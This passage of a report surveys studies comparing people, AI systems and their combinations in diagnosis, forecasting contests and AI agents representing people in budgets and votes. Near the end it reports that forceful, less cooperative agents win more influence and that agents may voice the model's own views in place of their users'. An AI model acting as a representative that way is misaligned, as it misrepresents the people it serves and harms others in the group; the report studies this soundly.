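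Combining two people's answers was never more accurate than using the AI alone, even for predicting rearrests, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than one person. Shared errors explain much of the shortfall. In five of the six sets, people's answers were more closely correlated with one another's than with the AI's, so the second person often made the same mistake as the first.

Most of the AIs were also modest by current standards. The rearrest model used only a person's age and number of earlier crimes, and the newest system was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. Because the tree already did less well than these AIs, a stronger AI would probably widen the gap unless the people improved too.

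The tree lets a clinic choose which mistakes to risk. An image classifier gives a probability of cancer, and the clinic sets the threshold at which that counts as a yes. If the threshold is zero, the AI's answer is always yes, so both people must say no to clear a patient. If it is at the maximum, both people must say yes to diagnose cancer. Settings in between trade missed cancers against false alarms, whereas a human majority vote offers only one balance between them.

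### Advice compared with independent answers

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree directly with giving people AI advice. It used ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects that included skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake hotel reviews and false headlines. The tree did better in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points in the pooled data.

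The difference comes from how each method settles disagreements. Out of every 100 cases, the person and the AI disagreed in about 34. The AI was right in 21 of these and the person in 13. People who saw correct advice that contradicted them accepted it only 34 percent of the time, and they rejected wrong advice 80 percent of the time. A second person who had not seen the AI's answer sided with it 71 percent of the time when it was right, but opposed it only 47 percent of the time when it was wrong. These rates imply the following results for the 34 disagreements:

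| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI was right (21 cases) | Right when the AI was wrong (13 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, without advice | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, without advice | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| The AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The last two rows matter most for choosing between a plural system and a single governor. On average, calling in a second person was no more accurate than always accepting the AI's answer, though the AI beat the combinations in some datasets and lost to them in others. But most of the tree's gain over advice came from letting a good AI's answer stand more often.

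When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people with no AI at all. The AI was right 77 percent of the time overall, so the tree gained more accuracy than it lost. It would lose more than it gained if an attacker corrupted the AI or if the cases were unlike those the AI had learned from. If the AI always gave the wrong answer and two people were each right 70 percent of the time, the tree would be right only when both people were, or 49 percent of the time. A city using the tree would still be better off than under a corrupted AI governor, but worse off than with one unaided official.

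The tree also has an advantage in this comparison because it uses a second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases, while the advised person works alone. A fairer test would give the advised person a colleague for the same number of cases.

The tree was usually more accurate than people advised by AI, even when the AI explained its answers. Berger and colleagues looked at 16 versions with explanations, and the tree was more accurate than 11 of them, about equal to two and less accurate than three. All three exceptions involved fake hotel reviews, which people detected 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. Because people were so close to chance, a human tiebreaker was of little use, and people would have done best on this task by deferring to the AI.

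The tree's advantage depended heavily on the second person. The tree beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was, when one of the better performers broke the ties, but lost by 1 to 3.3 points when one of the worst did. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every scan and keep its best specialist for the disagreements. The newest AI in these datasets was ChatGPT 3.5, and people may respond differently to advice from much better models.

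### Groups that did beat the AI

Some experiments did find synergy. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025), mixed groups of physicians and AI models from 2025 or earlier were the most accurate at diagnosing patients from written descriptions. The confirmation-tree paper by Berger and colleagues cites this work as evidence that separate human and AI judgments can cancel each other's errors, because people's mistakes resemble other people's more than a machine's. The mixed groups used weights fitted to a large amount of earlier data, which a hospital may have but a city facing a new question usually won't.

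In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) tested how well people and GPT-4o recognise emotions from photographs of eyes. They ran the model 100 times on each of two tests in February 2025 and compared it with thousands of earlier human participants. They then formed crowds of 5 to 90 members and took the answer most members chose as each crowd's answer. The crowds that mixed people with GPT-4o were nine-tenths human.

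| Who answers | First test | Second test, with more varied faces |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 71% | 62% |
| One run of GPT-4o, on average | 90% | 83% |
| A crowd of GPT-4o runs | 95.9% | 92.4% |
| A crowd of people | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| A mixed crowd | 99.9% | 97.1% |

The crowd figures are estimates from a statistical model, so they are not strictly comparable with the raw averages above. Still, larger crowds of people did better, while extra runs of GPT-4o added almost nothing, as is usual for repeated answers from one model. Here a human crowd beat an AI that was far better than the crowd's typical member, much as one would expect from Condorcet's theorem.

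However, emotion tests may favor crowds more than most tests do. Nobody can check what a person in an old photograph felt, so the answer key depends partly on what people agree the expression means. The mixed crowd's advantage over the all-human crowd was also small, at 0.1 and 1.1 points. A city would seldom ask dozens of people to judge each case.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from people who could talk with the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (November 2026) analyses 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in a chat with one of two models. Working alone, people answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 39 percent. Chatting raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 points with Llama.

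Those gains are over people alone, so by themselves they show only augmentation. But people with Llama also did better than Llama alone, which was weaker than people alone, and people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which was stronger than people alone. The meta-analyses seldom find that a pair does better than its stronger member. People even improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong, the pair was 4.6 points more accurate than whichever of them was more likely to be right.

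The same analysis applied its method to an older experiment in which people saw an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people alone. Being able to question the AI and challenge steps in its reasoning therefore seems to matter, although the two experiments also used different tasks and different AIs. In the newer experiment, people whose messages took account of what the AI knew did better than others when working with it, but no better when working alone. This correlation may arise simply because good prompts get good answers.

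As with debates between models, some of the gain may come simply from the extra turns. The models' age is a bigger limitation. The questions come from a benchmark called MMLU, and Margondai and colleagues note that leading models now score over 90 percent on it. A partner working with one of those models would have far fewer errors to catch than with GPT-4o.

### What people can add to a stronger AI

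A person who is less accurate than an AI overall can still improve its decisions if they have information it lacks. Suppose an AI predicts whether bus routes will run on schedule and is right 95 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent of the time on the 10 percent of routes with unrecorded roadworks. A driver who knows about the roadworks is right 99 percent of the time on those routes, but only 70 percent of the time overall. If the driver decides those routes and the AI decides the rest, their combined accuracy is 98.9 percent. Asking the driver to approve or reject every forecast would lose most of this advantage and encourage wrong corrections on other routes. Such cases may partly explain why division of labour was associated with better results in the meta-analysis.

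People without private information can still help if their mistakes differ from the AI's, but the mistakes may overlap more than a city would hope. In the ten datasets on advice, the second person was right in fewer than half of the disagreements in which the AI was wrong, so questions the AI got wrong were often hard for people too. Before giving people a vote, a city could check how often its officials are right on past questions that the AI got wrong.

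Finally, people need to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each task. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice, which is very different from the experience of an official who has worked with the same model for years.

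| What people received | Average effect against the better party |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | +0.12 |
| AI explanations but no feedback | −0.31 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 |

The bottom two rows suggest that an explanation can mislead people who never find out whether it was right, but help those who do. This evidence is tentative because only 24 results had both feedback and explanations, and even those are compatible with no synergy. Also, none of the experiments randomly assigned who received feedback, so differences between the tasks may explain the pattern.

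In three experiments for which Berger and colleagues had data on each task, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. That would reduce the loss from wrongly overruling the AI, but following it every time can only match its accuracy, so people who want to do better have to learn which of its answers to reject.

Officials need to see enough of an AI's mistakes to learn from them, and a very accurate AI makes few. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, an official sees only five errors in 100 decisions. A city can check ridership forecasts within a year of opening a bus line, so its officials could slowly learn from the errors in those forecasts. They would get almost no such experience with long-term housing policy.

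## Forecasting contests between people, bots and markets

Before a city builds a bus line, it has to judge the line's effects without being able to look them up. Forecasting contests come closer to that position than most tests, because the questions concern future outcomes that no model can have memorised. Participants give probabilities for outcomes such as how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter, and the organisers score them once the outcome is clear.

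Contests are still an imperfect test of policy judgement. Most questions resolve within months, so contests provide little evidence about forecasts of slower effects. The questions are usually about what will happen, whereas a council needs to know what would happen under each of its options. Futarchy's conditional markets are designed to address this problem. Contests also measure only accuracy, and forecasts cannot determine which goals to pursue.

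### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the average of

(p − o)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who gives the bus line an 80 percent chance of reaching 1,000 riders scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. The score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

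The forecasting platform Metaculus compares teams by a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against a team of professional forecasters is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

where each *p* is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. If the bots say 80 percent and the professionals 70, the bots gain 13 points if the event happens and lose 41 if it does not. An average of −20 means, roughly, that where the professionals gave the true outcome 70 percent, the bots gave it 57.

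### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has compared bots with professionals since 2024. Developers enter the bots, and the professionals answer some of the same questions, but the bots have no access to their forecasts. Metaculus reports that from January to April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions and ten professionals forecast on 99 of them. Metaculus built its bot team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the 99 shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

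Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score in every season:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

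The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. A season has too few shared questions to detect a small difference, so the teams may not be equal. In spring, for instance, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.9 to +2.4. But the improvement since the spring of 2025 is far too large to be chance.

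In the same summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding the 264 weaker bots lowered the score by almost 12 points. The pattern was similar in spring, when the top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and teams of 30 or more were clearly worse. A few bots with good records did slightly better together than the best of them did alone. This is a fair version of the best-member test, since Metaculus ranked the bots on a separate set of questions, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

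Pooling forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the people. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outranked every bot, but the bot team almost matched the professional team. By summer, only four professionals outranked every bot.

Many of these bots combine several models or repeated forecasts, so a bot's victory over people is not always a victory for a single model. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring contest, runs several research processes in parallel and combines repeated forecasts, according to its developer. The highest-placed open-source bot takes the median forecast from several companies' models, and includes Grok because its forecasts correlate less with the others'. Metaculus also enters simpler bots, which give one model a news summary and a fixed prompt. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of those reached the top ten.

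### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

People and bots compete individually in the Metaculus Cup. On 20 August, a bot called laertes led the summer standings, people were second and third, and bots were fourth and fifth (De Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting AI. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first time an AI had won the Cup. This is good evidence that the best AI systems can now compete with very good individual forecasters. But the ranking does not show how well the human entrants' pooled forecasts would have done.

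ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from that median. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, uses an ensemble of models and another model to produce the final forecast. The institute, which runs the benchmark, notes that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

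Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) disputes the finding. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection is reasonable. The superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update usually do better. The AI systems may therefore have matched a pool of superforecasters but not a team working together. Good Judgment also cites the professionals' large lead in Metaculus's contests, but that lead had nearly disappeared by spring 2026.

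Another objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and for these questions forecasters are given a recent market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market. According to the system's own explanations, it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices.

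*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because the price they saw was ten days older. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying that older price.

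A model that reads a market price and then adjusts it combines the crowd's judgement with its own. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 50. Copying the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, so the models' adjustments lost some of the benefit of seeing it. A city that gives its AI advisor a market forecast should therefore check whether the advisor improves on it.

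### A venture tournament that the best model won

Whether a mixed group of forecasters beats its best member depends on who is in it. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested this on 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They collected all predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before anyone knew the results. Twenty language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared every pair of projects and predicted which would raise more. A crowd of 346 managers collectively made the same comparisons, and three investors with business degrees each ranked all 30 projects.

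The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the average result of guessing.

| Who ranked the projects | Correlation with the actual ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| The three best models | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor | 0.67 |
| The best investor | 0.45 |
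| The crowd of managers | 0.19 |

Only the top-ranked combination, a pair of models, did better than Gemini alone, and its lead could easily be due to chance. Every pairing of a person with Gemini did worse than Gemini, as did every larger group.

A formula for averaging two standardised predictions explains most of this. If they have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and r₁₂ with each other, their average has a correlation with the outcome of

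(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + r₁₂))

The researchers report correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 between the investors and the top models. At 0.58, the formula gives 0.67 for Gemini and the best investor, which matches the result. The investor was much less accurate than Gemini and also tended to agree with it, so even the best weights would have added almost nothing. A different investor, as accurate as this one but whose ranking correlated with Gemini's at only 0.2, would have raised the pair to 0.77.

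Similar errors probably also explain why an equal vote among the three best models, Gemini, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, did worse than Gemini alone. Models in the GPT-5 family mostly had correlations of 0.80 or more with one another, so the vote gave two-thirds of the weight to one family.

Csaszar and colleagues identified Gemini as the best model only after seeing the results, so the combinations faced a harder test. On a second set of 26 projects, Gemini scored about 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 about 0.69. Someone who had chosen Gemini for its first result would still have done well, but would not have had the best model.

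The managers ranked the whole list badly but were good at spotting the big successes. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85 percent as much as the actual top five, compared with 50 percent for the best investor's picks. Several models' picks also raised more than 83 percent. An investor who wants to fund only a few winners might value the managers' ranking much more than its correlation with the actual ranking suggests.

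### A blend of a model and a market

Combining a model with a prediction market worked better in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm that stands to profit from good forecasts. In their system, several AI agents search the news and make forecasts, which a supervising agent then reconciles. The researchers combined the system's forecast with the market price, using the weights that gave the lowest Brier score, and tested each blend on questions not used to set its weights.

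| Questions | Market | AI system | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 |

On the heavily traded markets, the blend put two-thirds of the weight on the market and beat both the market and the AI system, even though the AI system alone was less accurate than the market. The researchers asked about each of 322 markets at five different dates, so the evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests.

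A general condition shows when a weaker forecaster deserves some weight. Let *B* be the better forecaster's Brier score, *W* the worse one's, and *c* the correlation between their errors, measured as the average product of the errors divided by √(BW). If the worse forecaster gets weight *w*, the blend scores

(1 − w)²B + w²W + 2w(1 − w)c√(BW)

Giving the worse forecaster a small weight lowers this score whenever

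c < √(B/W)

For the heavily traded markets, mixing helps if the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is below √(0.111/0.126), or 0.94. The blend's score implies that the correlation was about 0.82, low enough for the system to help. Forecasters who are closer in skill can have more similar errors and still benefit from mixing. A forecaster with twice the market's Brier score would need a correlation below 0.71.

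On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the blend seems to have failed because the AI system already had the market price. The system's score of 0.075 matches the one Alur and colleagues report for it when its prompt includes the price. Without the price, it scored 0.085. Combining information from the market and the model therefore beat using either alone on these questions too, but adding the price a second time did not help. The small sample also made the blend's weights uncertain, and the AI system's weight could plausibly range from 42 to 100 percent.

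### Recent news, and models without it

An AI system needs recent news to add anything to a market whose traders read the news every day. Alur and colleagues tested this on 64 markets that were still open in August 2025. With search but no access to market prices, their system had a Brier score of 0.100 (lower is better), compared with 0.111 for the market. With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50 percent.

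Search also determined whether a supervising agent was useful. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the plain average of ten forecasts by the system's agents scored 0.1140 (lower is better). A supervisor that only read those forecasts and gave its own answer scored 0.1168, because it overweighted outliers. A supervisor that looked up the facts on which the forecasts disagreed scored 0.1125. The gain is small, but it suggests that discussion among similar agents is more useful when it brings in new information.

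A panel of models can forecast poorly without search. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, trained on data up to early 2023, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On 208 of the questions, the market's Brier score at closing was 0.098, where lower is better, against 0.266 for the models' average.

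The closing price reflects news that the models could not have known, so Douven also compared the models with the market price from the date each model's training data ended. The market still had about half the models' error, even though some models may have seen the answers to older questions in training. Recent news therefore explains only part of the market's lead. The rest may come from traders' knowledge, their skill or the way prices combine their views.

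On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the plain average scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. Douven then used 160 older questions to learn a weight for each model. The best learned rule scored 0.241 on the same 94 questions, better than each individual model but only slightly better than always answering 50 percent. It beat the plain average on just 46 of the 94, so its advantage came from large gains on a few questions.

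The learned rule gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, while a model's own accuracy had little effect on its weight. A rule fitted to past forecasts can make use of a forecaster that is wrong in a distinctive and predictable way, but an ordinary vote would count that forecaster's mistakes as support for the wrong answer.

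Aitchison and colleagues found that Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace, though it was only the third-best, which fits this pattern. All four researchers work at Mantic, a company whose bot competes in the Metaculus contests. They tested the models on past events, using questions that resolved between May and July 2025 and a simulated information cutoff, rather than in a live contest. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding an open-weight model that Mantic had trained for forecasting gained about 2.7. The models were all within a few points of one another, so a distinctive one could help without lowering the average much. In the venture tournament, by contrast, the people were far less accurate than the best model.

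### Pooling the professionals with the bots

Metaculus scores its professionals and bots as opposing teams, so their results do not show how well a joint team would forecast. But simple arithmetic gives a lower limit. Suppose a joint forecast is the average of the two teams' probabilities, *a* and *b*, for what actually happened. Because of the shape of the logarithm,

ln((a + b)/2) ≥ (ln a + ln b)/2

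The joint forecast therefore scores at least as well as the two teams' average score on every question. The professionals led the bots by 0.26 points in summer 2026, so the joint forecast could have trailed the professionals by at most 0.13 points on average and would have beaten the bots by at least 0.13.

The joint forecast beats this limit whenever the teams disagree. If the bots forecast 80 percent and the professionals 70, the joint forecast is 75 percent, which beats the average of their scores by 0.2 points if the event happens and by 2.0 points if it does not. The professionals did better than the bots on 64 percent of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the teams evidently disagreed quite often. A joint team would therefore probably have beaten both in 2026, though only a test could show by how much.

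This near-guarantee holds only because the teams are so evenly matched. If the bots led by 20 points, as the professionals did in spring 2025, an equal mix could trail the bots by up to 10 points. The professionals would then merit an equal share of the forecast only if they disagreed with the bots in useful ways. Otherwise, their share would have to be smaller.

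## Experiments in which AI agents represent people in policy decisions

Few residents have time to argue for what they want in every decision, but an AI agent could do it for them in meetings they cannot attend. Anthis and colleagues tested whether people prefer this to giving their views to a single AI that decides alone.

### Three ways to write a budget

The 746 participants came from an online survey platform, with quotas that matched the US population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each participant went through three processes in random order, each time dividing a budget among four priorities on a different AI policy topic. The privacy budget, for example, covered consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data and paying people for their data.

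In Direct Discussion, the participant joined a text chat with four AI agents playing invented people. In Pluralistic Agents, an agent interviewed the participant and took their place in the chat. In Single AI, one model interviewed the participant and then wrote the budget alone.

After finishing all three, participants rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10. Direct Discussion averaged 7.6, Pluralistic Agents 6.9 and Single AI 6.1, and the difference between each pair is too large to be chance.

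### How much of the gap the agents closed

Anthis and colleagues report that agent representatives recovered 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. The share recovered is

(agents − single AI) / (direct − single AI)

With the ratings out of 10, this is 0.8/1.5, or about 53 percent. The 68 percent matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, which asked, for example, whether the process was "wonderful" and "pleasant to use". The other measures give different answers again:

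| Measure | Agents' lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rating out of 10 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points | 53% |
| Questionnaire after each process | 0.26 standard deviations | 0.38 | 68% |
| Quick ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Perceived fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

"About half" is therefore a safer summary of the satisfaction result. The remaining difference in perceived fairness between agents and direct participation could be due to chance.

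The wording of the final question may also have helped the agents. It described the representative as one "who advocated for your views" and the single AI as reasoning "without any additional input", although that AI had also interviewed the participant.

These results concern acceptance. The experiment did not measure whether any of the budgets was good policy, and the researchers say their simple task makes changes in group outcomes hard to identify. The experiment also provides little evidence about fairness between people, because each group contained one real person and four simulated ones. Participants with less cooperative agents more strongly preferred being represented to taking part directly, so in a group of five real people, a stubborn agent might please the person it represents at the expense of the other four.

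Direct Discussion was also a poor substitute for a meeting of citizens, because each participant talked only with AIs. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agent representatives with a discussion among people, which none of them had tried in the study.

Taking part in a discussion can change what people want, and people represented by AI agents might miss this benefit. Participants' own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points after Direct Discussion and 13.9 after Pluralistic Agents, so representation seems to keep most of the effect. But the experiment had no group that answered the same question twice without a discussion or agents in between, so some of the shift may be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers.

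### Which agents get their way

In 5,947 deliberations among agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues randomly varied each agent's instructions, place in the speaking order and underlying model. They compared the final budget with the one each agent's simulated person wanted, using the similarity score on which 100 means identical.

Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific percentages or spoke later. Asking for exaggerated percentages helped too, but less than asking for the true ones. Arguing from logic rather than emotion made no detectable difference. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the other four models, and Mistral Large had less.

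The researchers repeated the test with five Gemini models. Their estimates imply these differences in similarity to the represented person's budget:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Lowest instead of highest cooperativeness | 3.1 points |
| Asking for the person's true percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
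| Most influential instead of least influential Gemini model | 1.3 points |

These effects are small on a 100-point scale, but so is the benefit of being represented at all, which was about 6.2 points. The final budget had an average similarity of 75.0 to the budget of a person represented in the group, against 68.8 for someone represented in a different group. If the effects of instructions and speaking order add up, the most accommodating agent, which writes five words at a time, gives no numbers and speaks first, would raise similarity to its person's budget by only about half a point. An agent with the opposite settings would raise it by about 11 points.

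Two residents could each have one agent and still be represented very unequally. People who know how to instruct an AI, or can pay for a better one, would probably gain the most. Some differences may be reasonable, since a resident who cares a lot about a topic might want a more forceful agent. But if everyone learns to make their agent more forceful, every agent will be long-winded and stubborn. About 80 percent of the human participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a process.

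A city could reduce the inequality by limiting message length, rotating the speaking order, giving everyone the same model and asking every resident for percentages. It could also let the agents argue and then combine their final budgets by a published formula, so a long message would count only if it persuaded another agent. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any time, but they have not tested this.

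Agents can also agree too easily. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers had agents write rules for governing swarms of AI agents, and all 1,000 deliberations ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. Simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 percent of the time, but they also found it 69 percent of the time in the policy of a group where nobody represented them. Much of the apparent success therefore did not come from representation, and the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

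### Predicting what a person would choose

The participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. A stricter test is to compare an agent's choices with the person's own. Whether they match is central to augmented democracy, César Hidalgo's 2018 proposal that software agents could help citizens decide on individual policies instead of choosing a party's whole programme.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, contrast this idea with attempts to elect one AI to represent everyone. An "AI mayor" candidate in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

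The researchers tested their own approach with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. They trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Llama 2 7B was right 76.7 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B were right between 69 and 70 percent of the time. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a rule that assumed people always prefer policies from the candidate on their side of politics. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without.

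An error rate of 23 to 31 percent would be a serious problem for an agent that casts binding votes. But the test was harder than a real representative's job, because the models knew only facts such as a person's age, education, location and political leaning, and had seen none of that person's choices.

More recent models do better on a different task, but their average results hide large errors for some groups. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B predict how almost 11,000 Americans voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The models received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, both predicted about 85 percent of votes correctly, and their estimates of the Democratic candidate's vote share were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 percentage points.

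But Claude underestimated men's support for the Democrats by 8.5 to 10.6 points in every election and overestimated women's. Its predicted gender gap was about three times the real one. In 2020 both models put Native Americans' support for the Democrats almost 14 points too high, although this estimate is based on only 89 people. The error for Black voters was within one point.

A model can predict most individuals correctly and still be far off on the group's total if most of its mistakes favor the same party. Suppose it is wrong about 15 of 100 men. If it wrongly predicts that eight vote Republican and seven vote Democratic, the Republican total is one vote too high. If it wrongly predicts 13 Republican votes and two Democratic ones, the total is 11 votes too high, although the model is still right about 85 men.

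Taking a majority vote over five answers from Claude did not correct its mistakes, because it gave the same answer all five times for over 99 percent of voters. Instructions did not reliably help either. When Qi and colleagues told Claude to avoid under-representing the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community, its error for Native Americans in 2020 grew from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

Leaving gender out of the profiles cut Claude's largest gender error by 42 percent, and leaving out education cut its largest education error by 64 percent, with no significant loss of accuracy. But leaving out race made Claude underestimate Black voters' support for the Democrats by 18.5 points. A city would therefore have to test the effect of withholding each piece of information, because no general rule about hiding demographic facts would have worked for all three.

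### Interviews and absent owners

An agent that interviews people can rely less on their demographics to predict their views. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which long interviews made predictions of people's survey answers more accurate and less biased. The paper proposes agents for small investors in mutual funds, where fund managers normally vote on investors' behalf at company meetings. When the fund company Vanguard offered investors a choice of voting policies, only 2 percent of those eligible took up the offer. Buterin's proposal of personal voting agents for DAO members addresses the same problem, that people have limited attention to give to voting.

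Each agent would estimate the probability Pᵢ that its investor supports a proposal. If vᵢ is that investor's share of the fund, the fund's overall support is

Σ vᵢPᵢ

The fund could instead round each probability to a yes or no before adding. If every agent estimates a 60 percent chance that its investor is in favor, the formula gives 60 percent support but rounding gives 100 percent, so this technical choice could make a divided fund look unanimous.

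Fulay and colleagues do not test how accurately such agents would vote, and they warn that accuracy may differ between groups. They also hope that agents could eventually vote as investors would with more time and knowledge. That would be harder to check, because any difference between an agent's vote and the investor's own could be a mistake or an improvement.

Other researchers judge AI voting advice by profit. In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) find that votes in line with an AI's recommendations led to higher returns and better long-term company performance. This is evidence that the AI accurately represents investors who want only money, but not that it represents investors who would give up some profit for lower emissions.

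Habermolt, a public website, lets AI agents deliberate while the people they represent are away. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes and later joins debates it thinks it knows enough about. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a joint statement and ranks all the proposed statements. Habermolt then combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which picks a winner from head-to-head comparisons.

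*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found that opinions AI agents wrote without a fresh interview were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 without a fresh interview and 0.649 with one (higher means more alike). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user did not make opinions more distinctive. The agents may have expressed the model's views and left out their users' views. The evidence for this is limited because the study did not directly compare agents' opinions with what users would have written themselves, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, people who agree to an interview may be unusual, and similar wording can hide different positions.

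Users can correct anything their agents write, but of 91 people whose agents ran on the site, only eight had revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Corrections also apply only to future debates, so a user would have to find and fix each earlier mistake by hand, which takes longer the more the agent does.

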